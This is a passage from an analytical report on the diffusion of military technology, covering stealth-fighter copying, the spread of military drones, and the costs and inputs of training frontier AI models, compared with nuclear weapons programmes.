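Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Gilli and Gilli had little information about the J-20's radar and sensor software, so they inferred from reported trouble with the flight controls that this software was probably poor. They also compared an estimated price of $100–120 million for a J-20 with $143 million for an F-22 and concluded that copying saved only 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. A copier should also save mainly on research, which the price of one more aircraft may not show.

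The choice of cases is a bigger problem. In 1906 Germany already led Britain in chemicals and some kinds of steel, whereas in the 1990s the only combat aircraft China had built were based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China may have been slower because it started further behind, not because copying had become harder. Gilli and Gilli's best answer is Japan, which was rich and excelled at high technology. Its F-2 fighter, developed with American help, was still no better than the American F-16 it was based on, and cost at least twice as much.

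### Has China caught up since 2019?

China has made much progress since the article appeared. At the 2018 Zhuhai airshow, three of the four J-20s on display had Russian engines, but by the 2021 show the J-20 was flying with Chinese ones. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025) cites an estimate that China builds 120 J-20s a year. At that rate, China would build as many J-20s in less than two years as the total number of F-22s ever made, although the United States also produces the F-35. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, has flown from the Fujian. Mint reports that China may put an even newer generation of fighters on its carriers before the United States does.

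The Strategist's article suggests that China has at least matched the United States technically and may have overtaken it. That claim rests partly on a military parade, which shows what weapons a country can build but not how well those weapons work. The production estimate comes from the Mitchell Institute, part of the American Air Force Association, which was arguing for more American fighters. The estimate is good evidence that China has solved its manufacturing problems, but much weaker evidence that a J-20 could defeat an F-22.

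This does not clearly refute Gilli and Gilli, who wrote that China was not destined to fail, only that it could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years to go from the start of the project to service. On that measure, copying saved China little time, and its later success does not change that. But nobody knows how long China would have taken without the stolen files. Since it started from a much lower base and still took about as long, the files may have helped a good deal.

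The article's thesis allows for eventual success, so it is less reassuring for the United States than the title suggests. China's J-20 entered service twelve years after the American F-22. That lead was long compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, but it was not permanent. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

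The political scientist Robert Farley raises a different objection in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (The Diplomat, 2019). He accepts the argument for the most complex weapons but points out that many of the weapons whose spread worries governments, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. If a cheap missile can sink a carrier, a state may not need to copy the carrier. Gilli and Gilli reply that missiles and other counter-weapons can cancel a rival's advantage but cannot project power far from home as a carrier does.

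A state can also buy a complex weapon instead of copying it, if the maker is willing to sell. The United States sells the F-35 to many of its allies. As a result, many more states fly stealth aircraft than could build them. The buyers still depend on an American supplier for parts and software, which gives the US government some control over who has the aircraft and how long they can keep it flying.

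### Stolen secrets and missing abilities

A spy ring led by John Walker told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. The information was not enough, because making them took computer-controlled milling machines more precise than any the Soviet Union could build. A state that lacks such machines might still buy them if exporters allow it.

Experience is harder to acquire, and even those who first had it can lose it. The United States needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, but repeatedly failed to remake it because it had few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion. The Air Force had full rights to the designs, so none of that money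 would have gone on discovering secrets, though some would have paid for ordinary plant and tools.

Stolen files are more useful to a state that has already built up its own industry. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the US congressional commission USCC, attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbed foreign technology, but notes that advanced systems are hard to copy. Designs that Chinese engineers could not fully use in 2011 may therefore have become more useful as China's factories improved, unless the aircraft had become obsolete by then.

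## Military drones

Andrea and Mauro Gilli predicted in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that armed drones would not spread to almost everyone, although many commentators then expected them to. The article resembles their later work on stealth aircraft, but it makes a forecast that ten years of fighting have now tested.

The article gives two reasons to expect military drones to spread slowly. First, building a capable drone takes facilities and experience that other industries cannot easily supply. Second, a drone is of little use without bases, communication links, trained staff and a doctrine for using it. Gilli and Gilli examined surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt these systems.

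In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) estimate that a single high-end drone needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, many of them to make use of the data it collects. The United States had more experience with drones than any other country, yet it blamed human error for 40 percent of its drone crashes. It also lacked the satellite capacity to fly more than two of its large Global Hawk surveillance drones at once over Central Asia and the Middle East.

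The opposing camp thought drones would spread fast because they were cheap, fairly simple and used many commercial parts. The American strategist T. X. Hammes expected many states, and even insurgents, to be able to strike across continents. The writer Peter Singer noted that even the Iraqi air force had learned to use armed drones. More than eighty countries already owned drones of some kind. In The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli replied that most of these drones were poor, and that Iraq's first drone strike had killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake. They wrote that counting drones without their support was like counting a country's trains and ignoring its railway lines.

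### Three classes of drone

The forecast did better for some drones than for others, because the price and the support differ so much.

| Class | Price of one | Support needed | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reusable aircraft, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 | About $32 million for a Reaper | Airfield, control station, crews and analysts, plus satellites for long range | 48 states in March 2025 |
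| One-way attack drones, such as Iran's Shahed-136 | Roughly $20,000 to $50,000 | Launchers, route planning, and a factory or a willing supplier | Iran, Russia, Ukraine, the Houthis in Yemen and others |
| Small drones built from commercial parts, above all first-person-view (FPV) drones | Often under $600 | Trained pilots, a radio or fibre-optic link, and a steady supply of parts | Russia, Ukraine and a large number of armed groups |

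The Reaper's price comes from robotics.press' *Conflict Assessment* (2026), an unverified tracker that cites procurement data, but the price is in line with what other governments pay. Small Wars Journal reports that Britain is spending £400 million on 24 new surveillance drones, or nearly £17 million each. The Shahed figure is a commonly quoted estimate, and other estimates are much higher.

An FPV drone sends live video to its pilot's goggles, and the pilot flies it into the target. According to Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to order 4.5 million FPV drones and spend a little over 110 billion hryvnia on drones of all types. Even if all of that money had gone to FPV drones, each would have cost about 24,000 hryvnia, or somewhat under $600. A government could buy more than 50,000 of them for the price of one Reaper.

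### Large drones

Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2016 that Turkey had failed to build its own version of the Predator, a twenty-year-old American drone, and was trying to buy Reapers instead. Turkey has since become the leading exporter. Drone Wars UK counted 34 states operating large armed drones in 2023 (Cole, *Armed drone proliferation update*) and 48 in 2025 (*Armed Drone Proliferation*). Of those 48, 23 had got their first ones from Turkey.

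Their judgement about war between states has held up just as poorly. They noted that only the United States, Britain and Russia had carried out drone strikes outside their own borders, and they thought drone wars between states were not viable in the near future. Cole counted twelve states that had carried out cross-border drone strikes by 2023, and Azerbaijan used drones heavily in its 2020 war with Armenia.

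Large drones remained difficult to build, and most of the 48 states bought theirs. The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson, commenting on a draft of the article, had expected most states to buy drones, but he also thought the buyers would in effect have to lease access to the American communications network (Anderson, 2014, in *Readings*). Turkey's customers avoided that by accepting a shorter range. A TB2 has a range of about 300 kilometres, which is too short for worldwide operations but enough to fight a neighbour or a rebellion at home.

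Few states have the global reach of the United States. In Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016), the political scientist Sarah Kreps divided the countries with armed drones into two tiers. The upper tier, America and a few allies, had satellites, data links and foreign bases. The lower tier flew Chinese-made drones. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer's ten-year review of his 2014 forecast, similarly finds that strategic drones have spread little and tactical ones widely. He thinks adoption-capacity theory predicted this fairly well.

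The difficulty of using drones is clearest in Africa. According to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, armies fighting insurgents in places such as Somalia, Niger and northern Burkina Faso often lack the fuel, communication masts and control stations the aircraft need, and a 300-kilometre range is short for countries of that size. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* adds that their successful drone strikes have mostly hit static targets. In 2022 Togo apologised for killing seven civilians it had mistaken for jihadists.

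Gilli and Gilli were wrong about how many states would have large drones and which wars they would be used in, but they were closer to right about how much a state gains from owning a few.

### One-way attack drones

The Shahed-136 is a small, slow, propeller-driven aircraft that carries explosives to coordinates set before launch. It doesn't have to return, find its own target or transmit video, so it needs much less of the support that Gilli and Gilli described. The loitering munitions in their study, such as Israel's Harpy, have a harder task because they must search for targets after launch.

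In 2016, some analysts doubted Iran's drones, partly because the country had a long record of showing off fake weapons. They also saw little reason to expect quick improvement from Russia, whose drones could hit only stationary targets. Iran then developed the Shahed, and Russia went from importing drones to mass-producing them, as Grey Dynamics' *Drone Warfare* describes. Being able to hit only stationary targets also matters little in attacks on power stations.

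Caithness Business' *The Drone War* reports that Russia launched more than 6,500 one-way attack drones in March 2026, though a regional business site is a weak source for this figure. If the figure is right and each drone cost $20,000 to $50,000, the month's drones cost between $130 million and $325 million, the price of four to ten Reapers.

The forecast was badly wrong about these drones because it assumed that a useful drone had to be sophisticated. But they have not spread to everyone. A government needs a factory to launch thousands a month, and the Houthis relied heavily on Iran. It is hard to say how many states and armed groups have them, because Drone Wars UK leaves them out of its list of states and the main count of armed groups does not separate them from other types.

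### Small drones

Armed groups have taken up small drones faster than any other weapon discussed so far. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The groups include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, by the Danish research institute DIIS, gave an earlier figure of just over 65 groups known to possess drones. Growth alone cannot explain the difference, and ACLED probably counts many small local groups that DIIS leaves out.

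Many armed groups evidently consider drones worth using, although Gilli and Gilli had argued that terrorists would find mortars and car bombs much more cost-effective. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes rapid adoption in Myanmar to commercial components, open-source knowledge, informal networks for sharing it and improvised workshops. In Latin America, the number of groups using armed drones rose from five in 2024 to nineteen in 2026, according to ACLED data in Infobae's *Ecuador emerge como nueva frontera del uso criminal de drones armados* (2026). A modified commercial drone there costs $600 or more.

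The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED counted one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, more than twice as many, so the increase is much clearer than the number of attacks.

The damage per attack is still modest. Only about one in three of the Latin American incidents killed anyone. In West Africa, United Nations monitors found that al-Qaeda's Sahel branch mostly drops mortar rounds and altered hand grenades from Chinese-made DJI Mavic 3 drones, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). Conventional air strikes still cause about 80 percent of the deaths from aircraft and drones in Africa's jihadist conflicts. Non-state drone attacks are also concentrated geographically, with more than 90 percent in the Middle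 East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

Small drones have mattered most in Ukraine. Gilli and Gilli wrote that the spread of drones with little endurance, sensing or computing power was not very relevant to international stability. FPV drones have little of these capabilities, yet Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council now attributes about 60 percent of Russian losses to them (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026)). The council has an interest in praising Ukraine's weapons, but Matlack and Gill (2026), in a report for the London School of Economics, attribute up to 80 percent of casualties to drones in general.

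Ukraine's output is hard to pin down because officials mix plans, capacity and actual production:

| Source of the figure | Drones a year |
|---|---|
| Independent analysts, all types, 2025 | About 4 million |
| Independent analysts, all types, 2026 | 5 to 6 million |
| Deputy defence minister Serhii Boiev, plan for 2026 | Over 7 million |
| Yegor Firsov, a serving soldier and former member of parliament, FPV drones only, 2026 | 8 to 9 million |
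| President Zelensky, capacity | 10 million |

The analysts' figures, cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*, are the safest of these to rely on. The same article gives Ukrainian intelligence's estimate that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. That estimate comes from Russia's enemy and may be too low. Either way, both countries make far more drones than any state did in 2016.

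### Calcara and colleagues on skilled forces

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues disputed the expectation that such a cheap weapon would help the weak against the strong. Both Gillis are among the five authors, so the article partly defends their earlier view.

Air warfare became far deadlier in the 1960s, when better sensors and missiles meant that a side could usually destroy whatever it could see. Attackers and defenders have since competed to find each other while staying hidden. Doing this well takes jammers, decoys, radars, secure communications and well-trained people. One view is that a drone is another aircraft that has to survive this competition, so it will be most effective for those who already have the supporting equipment and people.

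The article uses the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the enclave over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020, to test whether drones give attackers an advantage, make weak and strong sides more equal, and end close combat. Azerbaijan was already the stronger side, though many observers credited drones with its victory. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion to Armenia's $638 million. Turkey also supplied Azerbaijan with drones, jammers, skilled troops and advice. Armenia, losing and short of money, resorted to ballistic missiles rather than using drones as a cheap equaliser.

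Armenian mistakes made the drones more effective. Troops moved in large groups, in the open and by day, and lost about a third of their tanks. The drones did less well against Russian jammers and better air defence systems, but too few of these arrived, and too late. Fog kept the drones away from the decisive battle, in which about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers climbed through forests and ravines and took the city of Shusha in street fighting.

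This is good evidence against the idea that drones won the war by themselves. It is weaker evidence about drones in general, because the study covers only drones over 600 kilograms and its cases end before the fighting that began in February 2022. The war in Ukraine is a harder test of all three claims.

Infantry still have to take ground in close combat, but drones have changed how they fight. Nobody moves in the open as the Armenians did. Firsov says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups, which once numbered in the dozens, now often consist of a few people.

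On the ground, drones have mostly helped the defender. RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) quotes Boiev saying that they have created a zone up to 20 kilometres deep in which Ukraine can hit Russian forces. This supports Calcara and colleagues, who did not expect drones to favour attack. Long-range strikes, however, are evidence against their view. They wrote that successful strikes over territory protected by air defences would be one sign that drones give attackers an advantage. TechRadar reports that in 2026 Ukrainian drones hit an oil terminal in St Petersburg, and that some have reached targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia. Attackers may lose most of the drones they send, but they can afford those losses if each one is cheap.

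Calcara and colleagues' argument is weakest on whether drones help the weaker side in a war catch up with the stronger. They expected the stronger side to be more likely to use drones. But Ukraine, the weaker side, took up FPV drones in 2023 because it was running out of artillery shells. The theory of a drone revolution predicts that weaker sides will turn to drones in this way. Drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army for years, but they have not brought it victory. It has also needed help from its allies, whom it asked for $60 billion in 2026. Calcara and colleagues' warning that drones would not be enough to overcome inferiority in conventional arms still looks right, even though drones have narrowed the gap.

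Large drones have continued to perform much as the article predicted. The robotics.press tracker lists 24 Reapers among the 42 aircraft the United States lost in Operation Epic Fury in 2026. If that is accurate, even the United States, the most experienced operator of large drones, cannot protect them from an enemy with working air defences.

### What it takes to use drones by the million

An armed group can attach a grenade to a hobby drone in an afternoon, but fighting a war with drones takes an industry. Ukraine has more than 160 companies making FPV (first-person-view) drones alone.

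Fielding drones first requires parts. Officials say that Ukraine now makes many components at home, and Novyny.LIVE, citing the head of an arms industry association, reports that Ukraine meets all of its demand for drones. But Ukrainian-assembled drones may still contain foreign motors, batteries, cameras or magnets, and China dominates the supply of many of these. This gives the Chinese government some power over both the Ukrainian and Russian armies, but it has less control over small buyers. Most of the drones that Colombian groups use come from China through ordinary online shops, and Díaz (2026), in *Colombia es el país con más ataques con drones en América Latina*, describes how buyers with clean records, front men and smugglers pass them on.

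Training large numbers of pilots is harder than mass-producing drones. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability, and they want European armies to build a large training system modelled on Ukraine's. Rich armies are not well prepared for this. Dominika Kunertova notes that Western forces have mostly had no units for small drones, and expects it to be difficult for them to move from a few expensive aircraft to thousands of cheap ones. In Horowitz's terms, small drones cost little money, but an army must reorganise a good deal to use them on a large scale.

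An enemy can also jam an FPV drone by flooding the frequency of its radio link. Manufacturers respond by changing frequencies or by replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Some Colombian groups already have fibre-optic drones, but the three West African jihadist groups that United Nations monitors examined do not.

Drone designs can become outdated quickly because each countermeasure prompts a response. In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, or about six a day. Designs are also copied. A Czech company has been supplying Ukraine with fibre-optic drones based on technology from captured Russian ones. China, by contrast, took about twenty years to copy a stealth fighter.

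### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

In July 2015, researchers in AI and robotics published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons, an arms race would follow and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would sooner or later reach the black market.

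This described FPV drones very accurately, much better than Gilli and Gilli's forecast did a year later. But the letter was about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and it explicitly excluded drones whose targets a person chooses. People choose the targets for most of the drones in Ukraine and nearly all of those held by armed groups.

Jamming is now making the two kinds more alike. Anderson expected in 2014 that attacks on communication links would create pressure to automate parts of a drone's work. The usual result is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and software on the drone tracks its image and steers the last stretch, even if the link fails. This takes only a camera and a small computer, so it adds little to the price. A person still chooses the target, but the drone no longer needs that person at the moment of attack,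 and software that can follow a vehicle is similar to software that can look for one.

Drones that search for their own targets or fly in coordinated swarms remain much less common. Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to help develop AI drone swarms, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The United States has the money and the companies, but Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow its armed forces.

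The letter was therefore right that raw materials would not hold these weapons back, but it underestimated the other obstacles. For now, the weapons still need reliable software, data from real battles to train it on, and armed forces willing to trust it. The software is the easiest of the three to copy once somebody has made it work. An armed group that already buys its drones online would not need to understand the guidance program to install it.

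## The cost of training the most capable AI models

Software is easy to copy, and some writers argue that AI in general is open to far more actors than nuclear weapons ever were. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, writes that "AI faces low and declining entry barriers" and rates the barriers to nuclear weapons as very high. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that "AI has far lower barriers to entry" because nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 point that AI "advancements occur in small laboratories and computing clusters".

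All three papers also contain evidence against the claim. Dasdan puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars. Makrehchi is thinking mostly of models whose weights are already public, and expects production to stay concentrated in a few firms. Kissinger and Allison called China the only other AI superpower, which would be odd if a small laboratory were enough. Training a new frontier model is very different from running an old one, and outsiders can roughly estimate what the training costs.

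### The price of a training run

To train a language model, a developer feeds text through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's weights until it predicts the text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The chips are still useful afterwards, so the cost of training depends on whether one counts their full price or only the value they lose during training.

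Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculated both. They assumed that a chip loses value because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, which leaves it worth about 72 percent of its price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly

cost = *V* × (*H* / 8,760) × 0.32,

where *V* is the value of one chip at the start, *H* is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value. A chip worth $10,000 would lose about $800 in a ninety-day run. On this basis, with electricity included, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A developer that can rent its chips needs something closer to the first sum, although Cottier and colleagues found that cloud rental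 prices gave costs about twice as high on average.

The lower figure grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 among models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out. At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth has since been slower, at least among models whose costs outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. The writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch AI's data and finds that the highest known training cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. It therefore about doubled each year, whereas 2.4-fold annual growth would have multiplied it by about 18 over the same period. These data cover only some models, so a billion-dollar run may already have taken place without appearing in them.

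The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, because developers first test many ideas in smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The cost of staying at the frontier can rise even when a single run gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, although the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

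Epoch AI's staff also worked on the study by Cottier and colleagues and on most other estimates of this kind, so these figures are not independent of one another. OpenAI's accounts provide a partial check. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports, citing audited figures published by the Financial Times, that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. That includes research costs other than compute, so it is compatible with $9 billion for research compute. The company spent $34 billion in total and had revenue of about $13 billion.

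At these costs, it is hard to call AI cheap next to nuclear weapons. Adjusted for inflation, Grok 4's final training run cost about as much as the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimate for the cheapest programme able to make one nuclear bomb a year. It cost roughly twenty times Kemp's low figure for a small centrifuge plant. A state that wants a bomb must also get past inspectors, sanctions and possibly air strikes. An American AI company faces no comparable obstacles, and it can sell what it makes. If AI is easier to enter, these differences probably explain it better than cost does.

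### Chips, data centres and electricity

Cottier and colleagues also broke down the cost of developing four models, GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, from the first experiments to publication. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64 percent, research staff for 29 to 49 percent and electricity for only 2 to 6 percent. The newest of these models dates from 2023, and the staff share is based on guesses about how much time each contributor spent.

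The split also depends on counting only the value the hardware lost, not its full price. The Manhattan Project's accounts included the full price of Oak Ridge in the cost of the bomb. If GPT-4's cost likewise includes the full $800 million for its hardware, the staff share drops to roughly 5 to 10 percent, not far above the 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget that went to Los Alamos. For a newcomer that has to buy its own hardware, training a frontier model is mostly an industrial expense, as making fissile material was.

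A developer can buy chips, chiefly from Nvidia, rent them from a cloud company, or design its own, as Google does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large systems of such chips from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips in them and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. The cost of the hardware grew 1.9-fold a year, and the power it needed doubled each year.

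| Leading system | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2019 | 27,648 | 13 MW | About $200 million |
| Colossus, xAI, March 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2030, if the trends continue | 2 million | 9,000 MW | $200 billion |

The compute used in the largest training runs grew even faster, by about 4.2 times a year, because developers also ran them for longer. Each year, the performance of the leading company-owned computing systems rose about threefold and the length of the runs rose 1.4-fold (3 × 1.4 = 4.2).

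An actor with a smaller system can do the same training run over a longer time. The length of a run is the compute it needs divided by the system's actual speed, which Pilz and colleagues assume is 40 percent of its peak speed. Grok 3, the predecessor of Grok 4, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Colossus, with a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, could do that in about two months. The largest public system, El Capitan at the Livermore laboratory, has 22 percent of that speed and would need almost nine months. If the trend held, the largest runs would nearly triple in size in those nine months. Livermore acquired El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so the US government apparently has some unused capacity to train large models.

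Companies now own most of this hardware. Their share of total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The United States hosted about 75 percent and China 15 percent. These shares are approximate because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers. The country shares are based on where the machines are, but a company in one country can rent machines in another.

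The largest sites have kept growing, and Kissinger and Allison's description of small laboratories does not fit this industry well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, lists the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the largest, with about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order of these three sites could easily be different. A site can also split its power among many jobs. Even so, the largest site can draw more than three times as much power as Colossus needed twenty months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one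 site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but supplying enough of it is difficult. Training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost around $22 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than 5 percent of the total training cost. A 1,000-megawatt site, however, needs a very large grid connection or its own power plant. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the wait for power affects a data centre's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

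Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on growth, since no existing industrial site uses 9,000 megawatts. They suggest companies may respond by spreading a training run over several sites. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, are more optimistic about power if the US government takes charge. They accept that power plants of more than 3,000 megawatts have taken about five years to build, while xAI built Colossus in just over four months. But they think that if the government used its legal authority to put a national project's orders first, gas plants already planned could supply 7,400 megawatts to one site by the end of 2027, at a cost of about $8 billion. The two forecasts differ mainly because a government can put itself ahead of companies waiting for turbines and grid connections.

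### Comparing the spending with the Manhattan Project

As of October 2026, four American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion that year, including $220 billion by Amazon (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The four companies together invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

The whole Manhattan Project cost somewhat over $40 billion in today's money, so the four companies spend as much about every three weeks. But the American economy is much larger than it was in 1944, and a share of national income is a better measure of effort. Berg and Ho calculate such shares for the peak years of the Manhattan Project and of the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon. Their figures imply an economy of about $30.5 trillion in 2025, which the last two rows of this table also use:

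| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | In dollars, for an economy of 2025's size |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 plans | About 2.4% | $720–740 billion |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | About 0.06% | $19 billion |

On this measure, the companies' investment is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak. The 2026 economy is larger than the 2025 one, so the true multiple is slightly lower.

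The comparison exaggerates how much anyone is spending on frontier models. The companies' total covers everything they build, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad. They also rent much of the computing capacity to customers, whereas the Manhattan Project had one customer and earned nothing. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Microsoft's cloud division grew 48 percent in a year, to $33.2 billion in the quarter ending in September, and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

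A single developer's research budget is closer to the cost of a weapons programme. OpenAI's research budget of $19 billion in 2025 was a little under half the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. As a share of the economy, it was about a sixth of the project's peak. A large state could afford that every year, but most small states and nearly all armed groups could not.

Revenue makes this spending possible but also makes it depend on investors, unlike wartime spending on the bomb. The Business Times describes companies taking on unprecedented debt and selling shares to pay for data centres. Alphabet, Google's owner, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026, after it reported slowing advertising growth and kept its spending plans. If investors stopped funding them, some developers might have to stop training the most capable models even though they still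 had the expertise.

Berg and Ho estimate that a national project, funded by the government at Apollo's share of GDP for three years, could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They acknowledge that money cannot fully remove the time developers need to test each increase in scale, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Since they wrote, the four companies' yearly investment has reached three times the Apollo figure. A national project could still help mainly by pooling the country's compute, which they estimate would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have.

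### Data, researchers and unpublished methods

Of all the inputs, data best fits the idea of AI as freely available knowledge. According to Our World in Data, GPT-4 trained on almost 13 trillion tokens (pieces of words), more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Much of the text that developers use is on the public internet, where newcomers can collect it too. The estimates by Cottier and colleagues exclude what developers pay for data, so they don't show how large a barrier this cost is. High-quality human text may eventually run short, and developers already use models to generate artificial training data. This replaces some of the missing text but takes more compute.

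Surprisingly few researchers develop the most capable AI models. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 listed 25 contributors and the GPT-4 report 284, while Google listed 941 for Gemini. Many contributors did little of the work. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical GPT-4 contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model, which would make the team equivalent to fewer than a hundred full-time people. This assumption is rough, and the lists leave out the people who built the chips and data centres. Still, the Manhattan Project needed far more, an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 scientists. The claim that AI depends on knowledge is most persuasive here, because a rival may need to hire only a few dozen of the right people.

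Such people can legally change employers and take their tacit knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Inflection, a start-up, trained one of the most compute-intensive models of 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and much of its staff. These moves can spread know-how to a new firm or concentrate it in an old one. An AI company has much less power over people who resign than a weapons laboratory, which can forbid its staff to work for a foreign rival, though the American authorities still failed to keep Zippe's knowledge of centrifuges in one country.

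Companies protect their methods mainly by not publishing them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. If about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on finding out what works, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival that already knew this could have saved at most about $4.5 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because some of that research was for later models and the rival would have to make the methods work on its own machines. It would still need around $500 million of compute for the final runs. A leak would therefore help a well-funded rival a great deal but a poorly funded one very little, at least at the frontier.

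### How many developers are at the frontier

The number of developers that can train the most capable AI models depends on where one draws the line. In 2023, the two most expensive models with public cost estimates were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI now singles out five frontier developers as having the most resources. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI fit that description, and all five are American or owned by American companies. By this strict standard, the number has grown from about two to about five in three years, all still in one country. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts finished models and the second counts companies with the means to train them.

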